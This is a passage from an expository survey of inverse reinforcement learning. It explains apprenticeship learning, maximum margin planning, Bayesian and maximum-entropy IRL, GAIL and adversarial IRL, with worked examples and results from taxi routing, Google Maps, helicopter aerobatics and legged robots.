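Abbeel and Ng's first experiments used a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 blocks. Each block had a one-in-ten chance of carrying a reward, and 30% of the agent's moves sent it in a random direction. The features recorded only which block the agent was in. With a few demonstrations, the algorithm came close to the expert's performance. A program that copied the expert's action wherever it had seen one, and otherwise moved at random, needed far more demonstrations because it had to learn each of the 16,384 squares separately. Two other imitators, which used one rule for a whole block, never reached the expert's level. The comparison somewhat favours apprenticeship learning, because only its algorithm could plan with the true dynamics.

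In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, the car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic, and could drive in any of three lanes or off the road on either side. Five features recorded which of these positions the car was in, and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the two researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The "nice" driver avoided collisions above all and preferred the right lane. The "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible. Two others kept to the right-hand side, one leaving the road to avoid cars and the other returning to it to hit them. The last stayed in the middle lane and ignored the traffic. For each style, the researchers ran the algorithm for 30 iterations and chose a policy by inspection.

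| Style | Time in collision, demonstrator | Time in collision, learned policy | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, nice | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Right lane, nasty | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Middle lane | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

The method imitated reckless driving as closely as careful driving, and the nasty policy spent slightly more time in collisions than the driver it learned from. Abbeel and Ng could not score the policies against a true reward, because nobody had specified one, but they noted that the weights mostly make sense. The middle-lane driver is a partial exception. The algorithm gave collisions a small positive weight even though that driver was indifferent to other cars, but it gave the middle lane a much larger weight of 0.813.

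Good results in the simulator depended on closely matching the expert's feature expectations. When the match is poor, the distance between feature expectations can rank policies wrongly. Brown and Niekum made one demonstration of safe driving with random lane changes and compared it with two policies. One avoided all collisions but preferred the right lane, and the other tried to hit cars. A worst-case bound on loss, based on feature expectations, was 5.51 for the safe policy and 4.11 for the dangerous one, so the dangerous policy looked better. Lane features are always active and collisions are rarer, so the safe policy's lane preference raised its bound more than collisions raised the other's.

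Abbeel then applied apprenticeship learning to physical machines in his doctoral thesis, *Apprenticeship Learning and Reinforcement Learning with Application to Robotic Control* (2008). He later helped recast IRL as a game between a person and a robot in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

### Maximum margin planning

A mobile robot often has one program that identifies what is around it, such as grass, trees and slopes, and another that plans the cheapest route. Somebody has to decide what each kind of terrain costs, and engineers usually did this by adjusting numbers and watching the robot. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, learned the costs from example routes instead. They wanted the teacher's route to beat every alternative, and to beat very different routes by more than similar ones. If f(y) is the total of each feature along route y, and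 y_E is the teacher's route, the weights should satisfy

$$w \cdot f(y_E) \;\ge\; w \cdot f(y) + L(y) \qquad \text{for every route } y$$

The loss L(y) measures how far y departs from the teacher's route, for instance by counting the places y visits that the teacher did not. The method allows conditions to be violated at a penalty, because real teachers are rarely consistent enough to satisfy all of them.

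There are too many routes to check individually, so the algorithm looks for the one that violates the condition most. It temporarily adds the loss to the rewards, which makes departures from the teacher's route more rewarding, and runs an ordinary route planner. It then moves the weights towards the features of the teacher's route and away from those of the planner's route, and repeats. If the planner still follows the teacher's route with the loss added, the weights have some margin for error.

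Ratliff and colleagues drew a single route along a road on a satellite image, and the learned costs produced road-following on a different part of the map. When they drew a route that stayed hidden among trees, the same method produced hidden routes. They also compared the method, maximum margin planning, with two alternatives on laser data collected by helicopter. The first, a classifier that predicted the teacher's next step, was right 70% to 85% of the time but produced poor routes. For the second, a trainer who had already seen the costs learned by maximum margin planning labelled regions as low, medium or high cost. These labels looked sensible but produced clearly worse routes than the learned costs did. This is good evidence for Abbeel and Ng's premise that people can show what they want more easily than they can put numbers on it.

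Abbeel and Ng assumed that the expert is trying to maximise a reward that is linear in the features. Ratliff and colleagues wanted only to reproduce the expert's behaviour on new maps, and took no position on whether a real reward explained it. In doing so, they gave up the guarantee that the learner would do nearly as well as the expert under every linear reward.

### Doing better than the expert

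In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire pointed out a drawback of that guarantee. A policy that matches the expert's feature expectations will do almost as well as the expert, but "also almost as badly", so an apprentice that learns from a poor driver will also drive poorly.

They set up the problem as a game. The apprentice chooses a policy, possibly a mixture, and an opponent then chooses the weights that make it look worst relative to the expert:

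$$v^* = \max_{\psi} \; \min_{w} \; \big[\, w \cdot \mu(\psi) - w \cdot \mu_E \,\big]$$

The opponent may not choose negative weights, which makes improvement on the expert possible. The designer must therefore define each feature so that more of it is never bad, for example by scoring the absence of collisions. An apprentice that collects more of every feature than the expert then outperforms the expert whatever the true weights are. Syed and Schapire proved that v* is never below zero, so the best policy in this game is at least as good as the expert's.

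Their algorithm starts with equal weights, finds the best policy for them, and compares its feature expectations with the expert's. It then shifts weight from features where the apprentice is ahead to those where it is behind, and after many rounds it mixes all the policies equally. The number of rounds it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Going from 15 features to 150 nearly doubles the number of rounds, whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound grows more than tenfold.

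Syed and Schapire tested both methods in a driving simulator with three features: speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. A bad demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, colliding 2.23 times a second. The projection method reproduced all of this. Syed and Schapire's program drove at medium speed, hit nothing and stayed on the road. It drove the same way with no demonstrator, so it had learned nothing useful from the bad one. It drove well because the designers had built their view of good and bad driving into the features.

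With a fast demonstrator who ignored collisions, the program kept up the speed and cut collisions from 1.1 a second to 0.5, which was still more than it had with no demonstrator. It couldn't slow down to avoid them, because the true reward might depend on speed alone, and a slower policy would then do worse than the demonstrator. Designers who don't know whether a feature is good or bad can include both the feature and its negative, but this forces v* to zero, and the program goes back to copying the demonstrator.

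### Imitation by way of a reward

In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the reward in each round of Abbeel and Ng's method as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from every policy the machine has tried so far. The machine then searches for a policy that the classifier labels as the expert. On this reading, the method is a form of imitation that never outperforms the expert and copies every quirk that shows up in a linear combination of the features.

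Christiano was most interested in what happens when the machine can't do everything the expert does. In his example, a person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the machine can't learn to do. Collecting stars is then the easiest way for a classifier to tell the two apart, so the algorithm rewards it. The machine spends its effort trying to collect stars and may score very few points, even if it could have matched the person's score by playing differently. His remedy was for the person to see which difference the classifier was using and stop collecting stars. This is easy in a game, but he expected it to be much harder where people and machines do a task differently.

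He still thought imitation had an advantage for safety. According to Arbital's *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, a system that fails to imitate an expert is unlikely to pursue an adversarial goal, and the harder problem is getting the best performance as AI becomes more capable. This advantage depends on the demonstrator behaving well, as the nasty driver shows.

Feature matching is still in use, sometimes without an explicit reward. In *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024) train a policy directly to reduce the difference between its feature expectations and the expert's. The projection method used this same difference as its weights. The new method also learns the features during training, so nobody has to supply them. It needs only the states the expert passed through, as in a video, and not the expert's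 actions. Given one demonstration of each of ten simulated control tasks, it scored 16% higher on average than competing methods. Jain and colleagues describe IRL as a problem in which "an agent seeks to replicate expert demonstrations", whereas Russell wanted to know what the bee was maximising.

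## Imperfect demonstrators: Bayesian and maximum-entropy methods

Real demonstrators make mistakes, and one mistake is enough to make a method that assumes perfect choices fail. Suppose the agent in the two-state task goes to B, stays there for eight more steps, then presses the wrong button and returns to A. An observer who assumes all ten moves are optimal must conclude that leaving B is exactly as good as staying. That is true only if A and B have the same reward, which is the degenerate solution that fits any behaviour.

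Maximum margin planning tolerates some violations of optimality, but *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that it has trouble when no reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. This happens when drivers make mistakes or respond to things missing from the planner's map. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm can match a flawed demonstrator only by mixing policies, and many different mixtures match equally well. In 2007 and 2008, two groups replaced the assumption of optimality with a weaker one, that people choose better options more often than worse ones.

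### Bayesian IRL

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat each action as evidence about the reward. Their model uses Q\*(s, a; R), the discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts optimally for reward R. The probability of an action rises exponentially with this value:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a;R)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a';R)}}$$

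The number α is the observer's confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. The observer starts with a prior, P(R), which gives the probability of each reward before seeing any behaviour. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior, the probability of each reward after seeing the actions:

$$P(R \mid \text{actions}) \;\propto\; P(R) \prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

An observer of the two-state task, with γ = 0.9, considers two candidate rewards with equal prior probability. The first is 1 in B and 0 in A, and the second is the reverse. The observer sees the agent switch from A to B. Under the first reward, switching has a value of 9 and staying has a value of 8.1. Under the second, the values are 9.1 and 10. With α = 1, the model therefore gives the switch a probability of 71% under the first reward and 29% under the second. Because the priors are equal, the posterior probability of the first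 reward is also 71%.

Each further move towards B multiplies the odds in favour of the first reward by e^(0.9α), and each move away divides them by the same factor. The table shows how strong the observer's conclusion is at different levels of trust in the demonstrator.

| α | First reward, after one move to B | First reward, after ten moves including one slip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 67% |
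| 1 | 71% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 98.9% | over 99.99% |

At α = 0, the observer thinks the agent acts at random and learns nothing. As α grows, the model approaches perfect optimality.

The denominator in the first formula depends on the reward, so the observer has to compute it separately for each candidate reward, although Ramachandran and Amir's formula for the posterior includes it in a constant. Without the denominator, the observer would compare only the two values of switching, 9 and 9.1, and would slightly favour the wrong reward.

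An observer also cannot infer α separately from the size of the rewards, because only their product appears in the formula. For example, a careful agent with weak preferences (α = 5, rewards of 0 and 0.2) acts exactly like a careless agent with strong ones (α = 1, rewards of 0 and 1).

The observer can put other knowledge into the prior. For a task with a few goals and many unimportant states, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior that puts most rewards near the two ends of the scale. For an adventure game, they use one that links the rewards of similar states, since it hardly matters whether a door is locked once the player has the treasure. They also prove that Ng and Russell's first algorithm is a special case of their method. It returns the most probable reward when the expert is optimal, the observer knows the whole policy, and the prior is Laplacian, which favours rewards close to zero.

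There are too many possible rewards to list, so Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk over a grid of them. At each step it picks a neighbouring reward at random. It moves there if the neighbour is more probable, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the neighbour's posterior probability divided by the current reward's. Over a long run, it visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability. Solving the forward problem for each new reward is slow, so PolicyWalk keeps the current optimal policy and checks whether it is still optimal for the neighbour. If not, a few corrections to the policy are usually enough.

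The average of the sampled rewards is also the right reward to plan with. The value of any fixed policy is linear in the reward, so the best policy for the average reward has the smallest expected loss over the posterior.

Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on random tasks with 10 to 1,000 states, using two flawed simulated agents. One had stopped learning shortly before reaching the optimal policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Their estimates were closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's, and the resulting policies had lower loss. But sampling takes a lot of computation. As late as 2022, Gleave and Toyer wrote in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in relatively simple environments.

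### Maximum entropy IRL

The 2008 maximum-entropy method kept Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner match the demonstrator's feature totals, and added a rule for choosing among the many ways of doing so. Suppose a driver has three routes to work, which take 10, 10 and 20 minutes. If her trips average 12 minutes, she must take the slow route a fifth of the time. The average does not determine how she divides her other trips between the two fast routes, and she might always take the same one.

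In 1957 the physicist E. T. Jaynes set out the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the probabilities that fit the known facts and are otherwise as uncertain as possible. Entropy, −Σ P log P, measures the uncertainty. Here the principle gives each fast route 40% and the slow one 20%, because nothing in the data favours one fast route over the other.

In general, let f_ζ be the feature totals along a path ζ, and f̃ their average over the demonstrations. The task is to maximise the entropy of P(ζ) while the expected features equal f̃ and the probabilities add up to 1. The standard technique attaches a multiplier to each condition, θ to the features and μ to the total, and sets the derivative for each path's probability to zero:

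$$-\log P(\zeta) - 1 + \theta \cdot f_\zeta + \mu = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

Z(θ) is the sum of the numerator over all paths. The multipliers θ are reward weights. Paths with equal reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e, about 2.7. For the commuter, θ is about −0.069 per minute, which makes the 20-minute route half as likely as either of the others.

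The same weights maximise the probability of the demonstrations, so a computer can find them by following a gradient:

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde{f} - \sum_{\zeta} P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta$$

The gradient is the observed feature totals minus the expected totals under the model. If θ starts at zero, each route has a probability of one third, and the expected average is 13.3 minutes. The driver's average is 12, so the gradient is −1.3 and the algorithm increases the penalty on each minute. It stops when the two averages match. The learner then has Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of performing as well as the demonstrator, with a single stochastic policy instead of a mixture of policies. When actions have deterministic outcomes, the problem also has no suboptimal local maxima where the search could get stuck.

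A road network has far too many paths to add up one at a time. The algorithm therefore makes a backward pass, from the ends of the paths to their beginnings. For each state, it calculates the combined weight of all paths onwards from there, using the weights already calculated for the next states. An action's probability is its share of the total weight at that state. A forward pass then starts at the origin and spreads probability through the network according to these shares, which gives the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying each state's expected visits by its features and summing over the states gives the expected totals for the gradient.

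An example in the 2008 paper shows how the maximum-entropy model differs from modelling each action separately, as Bayesian IRL does. Three paths with equal reward lead from A to B. Paths 1 and 2 share their first stretch and then divide, while path 3 is separate from the start. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a probability of one third. An action-by-action model assigns 50% to each of the two equally good choices at A, then splits the shared branch again, so path 3 gets 50% and paths 1 and 2 get 25% each. The percentages change for the return trip, although the roads are the same. In a larger network, the best route may not be the most probable under an action-by-action model, because that route loses probability at each junction with good alternatives.

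The maximum-entropy rule can also give odd results. If paths 1 and 2 differed only in which side of a small square they passed, most drivers would think of them as one route, but the model would still give them two thirds of the traffic together. Which model is better depends on how people choose routes. On the Pittsburgh taxi data, the maximum-entropy model predicted routes slightly better than the action-by-action model.

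### When the environment is random

The 2008 derivation works when each action in a given state has only one possible outcome. For environments with random outcomes, the paper proposed an approximation that multiplies each path's weight by the probability of the chance events along it. This approximation treats the agent as if it could partly choose how those events turn out.

Gleave and Toyer give an example, simplified from Ziebart's doctoral thesis. An agent can take a safe path to a goal or try a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and to disaster the other half. The goal has a reward of 1 and disaster −100, with no discounting. The maximum-entropy model gives the safe path a weight of e¹ = 2.72, a successful shortcut half that, and disaster almost none. It therefore predicts that a third of agents take the shortcut and that almost all of these agents reach the goal, although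 the shortcut's average reward is −49.5.

Making the disaster worse does not change this prediction, because that path's weight is already close to zero. An observer who sees everyone avoid the shortcut would therefore have to find another explanation, such as a dislike of the shortcut itself.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected the error. They maximise only the uncertainty in the agent's actions, given what it could know when it took each one. Future states cannot inform present choices. The backward pass becomes

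$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}$$

This is ordinary value iteration with the highest value replaced by a "soft" maximum, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. The method now averages over each action's possible outcomes before comparing actions, so the shortcut has a value of −49.5 and the safe path a value of 1, and the probability of choosing the shortcut is practically zero. The two methods agree in a deterministic environment.

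Ziebart and colleagues tested the new method on a simulated helicopter. They added noise to the actions of an optimal hovering controller and recorded five short flights. Maximum margin planning learned a poor controller from these flights because no reward made them optimal. The maximum causal entropy controller did at least as well as the noisy flights on the true objective, as the theory guarantees for this type of problem.

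### Boltzmann rationality

All these methods share an assumption that researchers call Boltzmann rationality, after a formula in physics. A person choosing among options with values U picks option x with probability

$$P(x) = \frac{e^{\beta U(x)}}{\sum_{y} e^{\beta U(y)}}$$

where β is zero or more. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best option. In Bayesian IRL, the options are actions, their values are Q\*, and β is α. In the original maximum-entropy method, the options are whole paths. In the causal version, they are actions again, but with soft values. With only two options, the same formula later became the standard way to learn from comparisons.

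*Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) describes the expert in this model as acting more predictably when the stakes are high. This reasonably describes many mistakes. The model also gives every demonstration some probability, so a single mistake can't rule out the true reward.

But the formula can never make a worse option more likely than a better one. Suppose a commuter wants only to save time but wrongly believes that the fast road is always jammed, so she takes the slow road on 19 days out of 20. An observer who doesn't know about her belief will conclude that she likes the slow road. With β = 1, the best fit is that she values it log 19, or about 2.9, units more than the fast one. Lowering β to treat her choices as less reliable makes the estimate worse, because halving β doubles the preference needed to explain them. Watching for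 another year makes the observer more certain of the wrong conclusion, because the model treats each day's choice as independent evidence when the same false belief caused them all.

Random mistakes tend to average out with more data, but systematic ones do not. Ramachandran and Amir got good results with a short-sighted agent, whose mistakes were systematic. But the agent looked almost far enough ahead, so these results provide little evidence of how well their method would handle larger errors.

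Levine and Koltun developed a method that tolerates one type of systematic error. Their example is a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor overall route. The method compares the demonstration only with small variations on it, so the route doesn't have to be the best one overall. It doesn't use the driver's choice of route as evidence, which is sensible if the choice was a mistake but otherwise discards useful information. An observer who wants to learn from that choice needs a model of the particular error, such as the commuter's false belief.

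### Neural networks

Maximum-entropy methods still needed hand-designed features and a forward problem that a computer could solve repeatedly. Neither was realistic for a robot arm handling objects whose physics nobody had modelled. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) kept the maximum-entropy model but replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network that computes a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed.

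The difficult part is Z, the sum over all possible trajectories τ. Finn and colleagues estimate it from M trajectories that the robot has tried:

$$Z \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{e^{-c(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}$$

Here c is the cost and q is the probability that the robot's policy would produce that trajectory. Dividing by q corrects for the policy producing some trajectories more often than others. The algorithm alternates between updating the cost and improving the policy a little. As the policy improves, it produces more low-cost trajectories, which contribute most to Z.

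Finn and colleagues gave a real robot 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task by moving its arm by hand. One task was to put a plate gently into a dish rack, where a hand-written cost function had made the robot crack a plate. Guided cost learning succeeded every time, and so did new policies trained on the learned cost function for other rack positions. Pouring almonds into a cup was harder. With the cup in a new position, the robot succeeded 84.7% of the time when it kept learning the cost function as it practised, but only 34% of the time when it trained a new policy on a cost function it had already learned. The method therefore produces a reusable cost function, but on the harder task that function was reliable only close to the demonstrations. Finn and colleagues suggest that one can keep the policy and discard the cost function.

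In the same year, Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL) questioned whether someone who wants only a policy needs to learn a cost. They proved that if the cost can be any function of states and actions, IRL followed by reinforcement learning produces a policy that visits each state and takes each action as often as the expert does. Their method trains a policy to match these frequencies directly. It adapts generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates fake images and another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. In GAIL, the discriminator learns to distinguish the learner's actions from the expert's, and the learner trains to fool it. The learner therefore competes against an actual classifier, as in Christiano's reading of apprenticeship learning.

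Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations from expert programs trained on the true objective. GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on the harder tasks. On a simulated humanoid it matched the expert exactly, while behavioural cloning never got above 60%. Cloning did better on a simple reaching task. It also needs no practice in the environment, whereas GAIL needed about as much as learning from the true objective.

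GAIL does not produce a usable reward because its discriminator learns what *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018) describes as a surrogate measure of similarity to the expert. When training succeeds completely, the best discriminator gives every action a probability of one half of being the expert's, so its output can't be used to train a new policy.

Adversarial IRL, the method that Fu and colleagues tested on the damaged ant, changes the discriminator so that a reward remains. Gleave and Toyer write its estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert as

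$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

where π is the learner's policy. When the learner matches the expert, D is again one half everywhere, but f is not flat. It equals the logarithm of the expert's policy, which under the maximum-entropy model is the true reward plus shaping. The method therefore splits f into a reward for states, g(s), and a shaping term, γh(s′) − h(s), which absorbs the rest.

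In theory, g then equals the true reward up to a constant, but only under strong conditions. The true reward must depend on the state alone, the outcomes of actions must be deterministic, and training must reach the best possible solution, which is not guaranteed. The environment must also allow comparisons between all its states. This fails if the agent can only alternate between two groups of states, as in Kim and colleagues' example, but letting the agent stay where it is solves the problem. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether the standard simulated robots meet the condition on comparing states. The need for a state-only reward matches what Fu and colleagues found with the ant.

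## What inverse reinforcement learning achieved in robots, driving and route planning

Route planning suits IRL unusually well. A road map supplies the dynamics, a turn has only one possible outcome, and GPS can record thousands of ordinary trips without anyone staging a demonstration. The largest tests of IRL on real human behaviour have therefore studied which roads people take.

### Pittsburgh taxis

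The taxi study in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* used 12 weeks of GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in over 3,000 hours. The researchers matched the readings to a road map, cut them into about 13,000 trips, and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They used a fifth of the remaining trips to learn the reward and kept the other 7,403 to test it.

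In their model, each of more than 300,000 road segments is a state, and each move between segments is an action. Every move has a negative reward until the taxi reaches its destination. The 22 features of a route are its mileage on each type of road, in each speed category and with each number of lanes, and its number of turns of each kind. The feature weights are the same for every destination, so every trip helps to estimate them.

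The researchers then gave each model the start and end of a test trip and compared its predicted route with the one the driver took.

| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips matched for at least 90% of their distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action-by-action model, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

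The maximum-entropy model matched 6.4 percentage points more of the distance on drivers' actual routes than the fastest-route model did. The action-by-action model, the kind that Bayesian IRL uses, beat the fastest-route model by 5.4 points. Learning preferences from drivers therefore mattered much more than which of these two methods was used.

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used the same recordings with more features, including traffic reports, the time of day and a separate penalty for each road segment. It also trained on 80% of the trips instead of 20%. Its model matched 82.6% of the distance, against 72.5% for the fastest route. Since both the features and the amount of training data changed, the comparison with the earlier study doesn't show which helped more.

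They also compared inferring a reward with something close to behavioural cloning, which counted the turns drivers had taken at each junction on trips to the same part of the city and predicted the most probable route from those counts. Its predictions matched only 62.5% of the distance, ten points less than assuming drivers took the fastest route. Giving it a more precise destination made it worse at predicting individual turns. Its accuracy was 85.8% when it ignored the destination and 59.3% when it divided the map into four million squares, because few earlier trips had ended in the same square. The reward-based model was given the exact destination and predicted 93.2% of turns correctly. It can learn from trips to anywhere, because the same rewards apply whatever the destination. This is good real-world evidence for Ng and Russell's claim that rewards transfer, although a neural network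 that shares information between junctions would be a stronger competitor than a table of counts.

The study is weaker evidence about what any particular driver wants. Ziebart and colleagues asked 21 students to choose among seven routes between two familiar places in six situations, such as rush hour or after snow. No route got more than eight votes in any situation, and 15 students changed their route depending on the situation. Yet the researchers fitted a single set of weights to all 25 taxi drivers, and those weights might not describe any one of them.

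The researchers hoped to build a device that recommends routes, but they found the quality of a recommendation difficult to assess, so they scored predictions instead. An accurate prediction may still be a poor recommendation, for example when a driver takes a slow road out of habit.

### Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applied the same family of methods to roads worldwide. The model has 200 million states. Google's researchers trained it on 110 million trips that people navigated with the app, and kept another 10 million for testing. The average car trip was 9.7 km long and crossed about 100 road segments.

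At this scale, the forward problem is the main obstacle. The maximum-entropy method sums over routes, including those with loops. If the learned costs get too close to zero, longer and longer routes make the sum infinite and training fails. Maximum margin planning avoids this because it needs only the best route, but it handles noisy behaviour less well.

The researchers combined the two in an algorithm called Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP). It assumes a driver chooses probabilistically among all available routes for the next H road segments, then follows the best route after that. RHIP is equivalent to maximum margin planning when H = 0, Bayesian IRL when H = 1, and the maximum-entropy method when H has no limit. The best setting was H = 10, which produced slightly better routes than the full maximum-entropy method and trained 70% faster. The researchers suggest that people may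 plan similarly, considering many options nearby and only approximating the rest of the trip.

The paper compares its model with a baseline that used predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things such as U-turns and unpaved roads. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the driver's entire route. The baseline was correct on 42.83% of car trips worldwide and the new model on 49.58%, a difference of 6.75 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 15.9%. The average overlap between predicted and actual routes rose less, from 69.07% to 72.08%. The paper also reports a 24.1% gain for mopeds and scooters, but only in nine metropolitan areas, because worldwide data were not available.

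The table shows where the improvement for cars came from. It gives the percentage of routes each IRL method matched in the same nine areas, both with a simple linear reward and with a much larger one that adds a neural network and a separate value for each connection in the road network. The hand-tuned baseline matched 42.7% of routes in these areas.

| Method | Linear reward | Larger reward model |
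|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Bayesian IRL | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| RHIP | 45.5% | 50.3% |

The larger reward model improves every method by four to five points. RHIP's advantage over maximum entropy is about 0.2 points, with a p-value of 0.051, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

Some of the 360 million values in the larger model compensate for errors in the map rather than reflect drivers' preferences, because the algorithm could change only the reward. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. The penalty for private roads sent the planner on a long detour, while real drivers went straight through, so the algorithm gave the gated stretch a large positive reward. In Spokane, the map showed a road as open when posts blocked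 it, and the algorithm gave that stretch a large negative reward. Both changes improve the routes, but anyone who read the reward as a list of preferences would wrongly conclude that drivers in Nottingham value the gated stretch for its own sake.

The paper acknowledges that its model will learn some rewards that do not match what users want. The recorded drivers were also using the app's navigation, so some of them presumably followed its suggestions, and their routes would reflect the app's earlier advice as well as their own preferences.

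Google has used the learned rewards to answer live requests for directions. This is the clearest case of IRL in everyday use, although the published gains measure how closely the routes match recorded trips, not whether people were happier with them.

### Helicopter aerobatics

Reward inference had a smaller role in Stanford's aerobatic helicopters than it does in the common short account, in which engineers inferred a pilot's reward function and trained the helicopter on it.

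In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (2006), Abbeel, Coates and colleagues taught a 13-pound model helicopter to perform flips, rolls and "funnels", in which it flies sideways in a circle with its nose or tail towards the centre. They first learned the helicopter's dynamics from a human pilot's flights, and five minutes of data were enough for the flips and rolls. Their reward function used 24 features to penalise departures from a target trajectory, large control inputs and sudden changes in those inputs.

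To find the weights, the researchers recorded the pilot and ran Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm, but its intermediate weights were "often unsafe to fly". Bad weights could destroy the helicopter, whereas in a driving simulator they do no harm. The researchers therefore followed the idea of IRL but did the inference themselves, raising or lowering the weights for features on which the helicopter differed most from the pilot. For the flip, they spent about an hour finding weights that worked in simulation. The real helicopter then oscillated, which it did not do when the pilot flew it, so they increased the penalty for sudden control changes.

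In a tail-in funnel, the helicopter flew twelve circuits with a typical position error of 1.5 metres. Expert pilots can maintain that accuracy for one or two circuits at most.

Inferring a reward mattered even less in the later work. In 2006 the team specified the target trajectories by hand. This worked for flips and rolls, but failed repeatedly for the "tic-toc", in which the helicopter points its tail at the ground and swings like an upside-down pendulum. In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) instead inferred the trajectory the pilot was trying to fly. The pilot demonstrated each manoeuvre about ten times, and they kept roughly the best five attempts.

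Their algorithm treats each attempt as a flawed copy of one intended trajectory, with its own errors and timing. It stretches or compresses the timing of the attempts so that matching moments line up, then estimates the trajectory that best explains them all and that the helicopter could fly. It repeats these two steps. Averaging the positions would not work, because the attempts run at different speeds and the average might be physically impossible. The engineers could also add advice, for example that a flip should stay in one place.

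Lining up the attempts also improved the dynamics model. The general model sometimes misjudged vertical acceleration by up to three times the acceleration due to gravity, partly because it ignored the air the helicopter sets in motion. The team used the aligned flights to find where in a manoeuvre these errors occurred and correct the model at each point.

The engineers chose a reward only after inferring the trajectory, and the reward penalised departures from it. They found that a fairly wide range of rewards worked, probably because the helicopter could fly the target trajectory almost exactly. Nearly all the learning was therefore about the trajectory and the dynamics. Abbeel and colleagues distinguish their approach from IRL.

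With the new method, the helicopter flew the tic-toc on its first attempt. In an airshow, the typical position error fell from 3.29 to 1.75 metres after the team added data from the helicopter's own flights to the model. The helicopter also landed safely with its engine off in all 25 trials. The pilot agreed that it flew better than he had in his demonstrations. This was possible because his mistakes varied between attempts, which let the algorithm separate them from what he intended. But a trajectory is a much narrower goal than a reward, since it gives no basis for choosing between manoeuvres.

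### Walking and parking

Reward inference contributed more directly to LittleDog, a four-legged robot built by Boston Dynamics. To cross rough ground, LittleDog has to weigh progress against the slope under each foot, its stability and many other factors. An expert cannot easily demonstrate how to do this, because planning every footstep across a whole terrain is hard for a person too.

Kolter, Abbeel and Ng, in *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning, with Application to Quadruped Locomotion*, asked the expert for two easier kinds of advice: a rough path for the robot's body, and the best next foothold in particular situations. If the expert picks foothold s′, it should have a higher reward than any other foothold s″ within reach. The expert's path should likewise beat every other path π:

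$$w \cdot \phi(s') \;\ge\; w \cdot \phi(s'') + 1 - \xi, \qquad\qquad w \cdot \mu_E \;\ge\; w \cdot \mu(\pi) + 1 - \eta$$

As in maximum margin planning, the expert may violate these conditions at a penalty, which here depends on the numbers ξ and η. The method sets the reward for a body position to the average reward of all the foot positions that go with it, so the same weights w appear in both conditions and can be learned from both kinds of advice in one calculation.

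The robot crossed the test terrain in 30 to 35 seconds. The fastest time by any team using the same robot in public trials on similarly difficult ground had been 39 seconds, although Kolter and colleagues warn that direct comparison is difficult.

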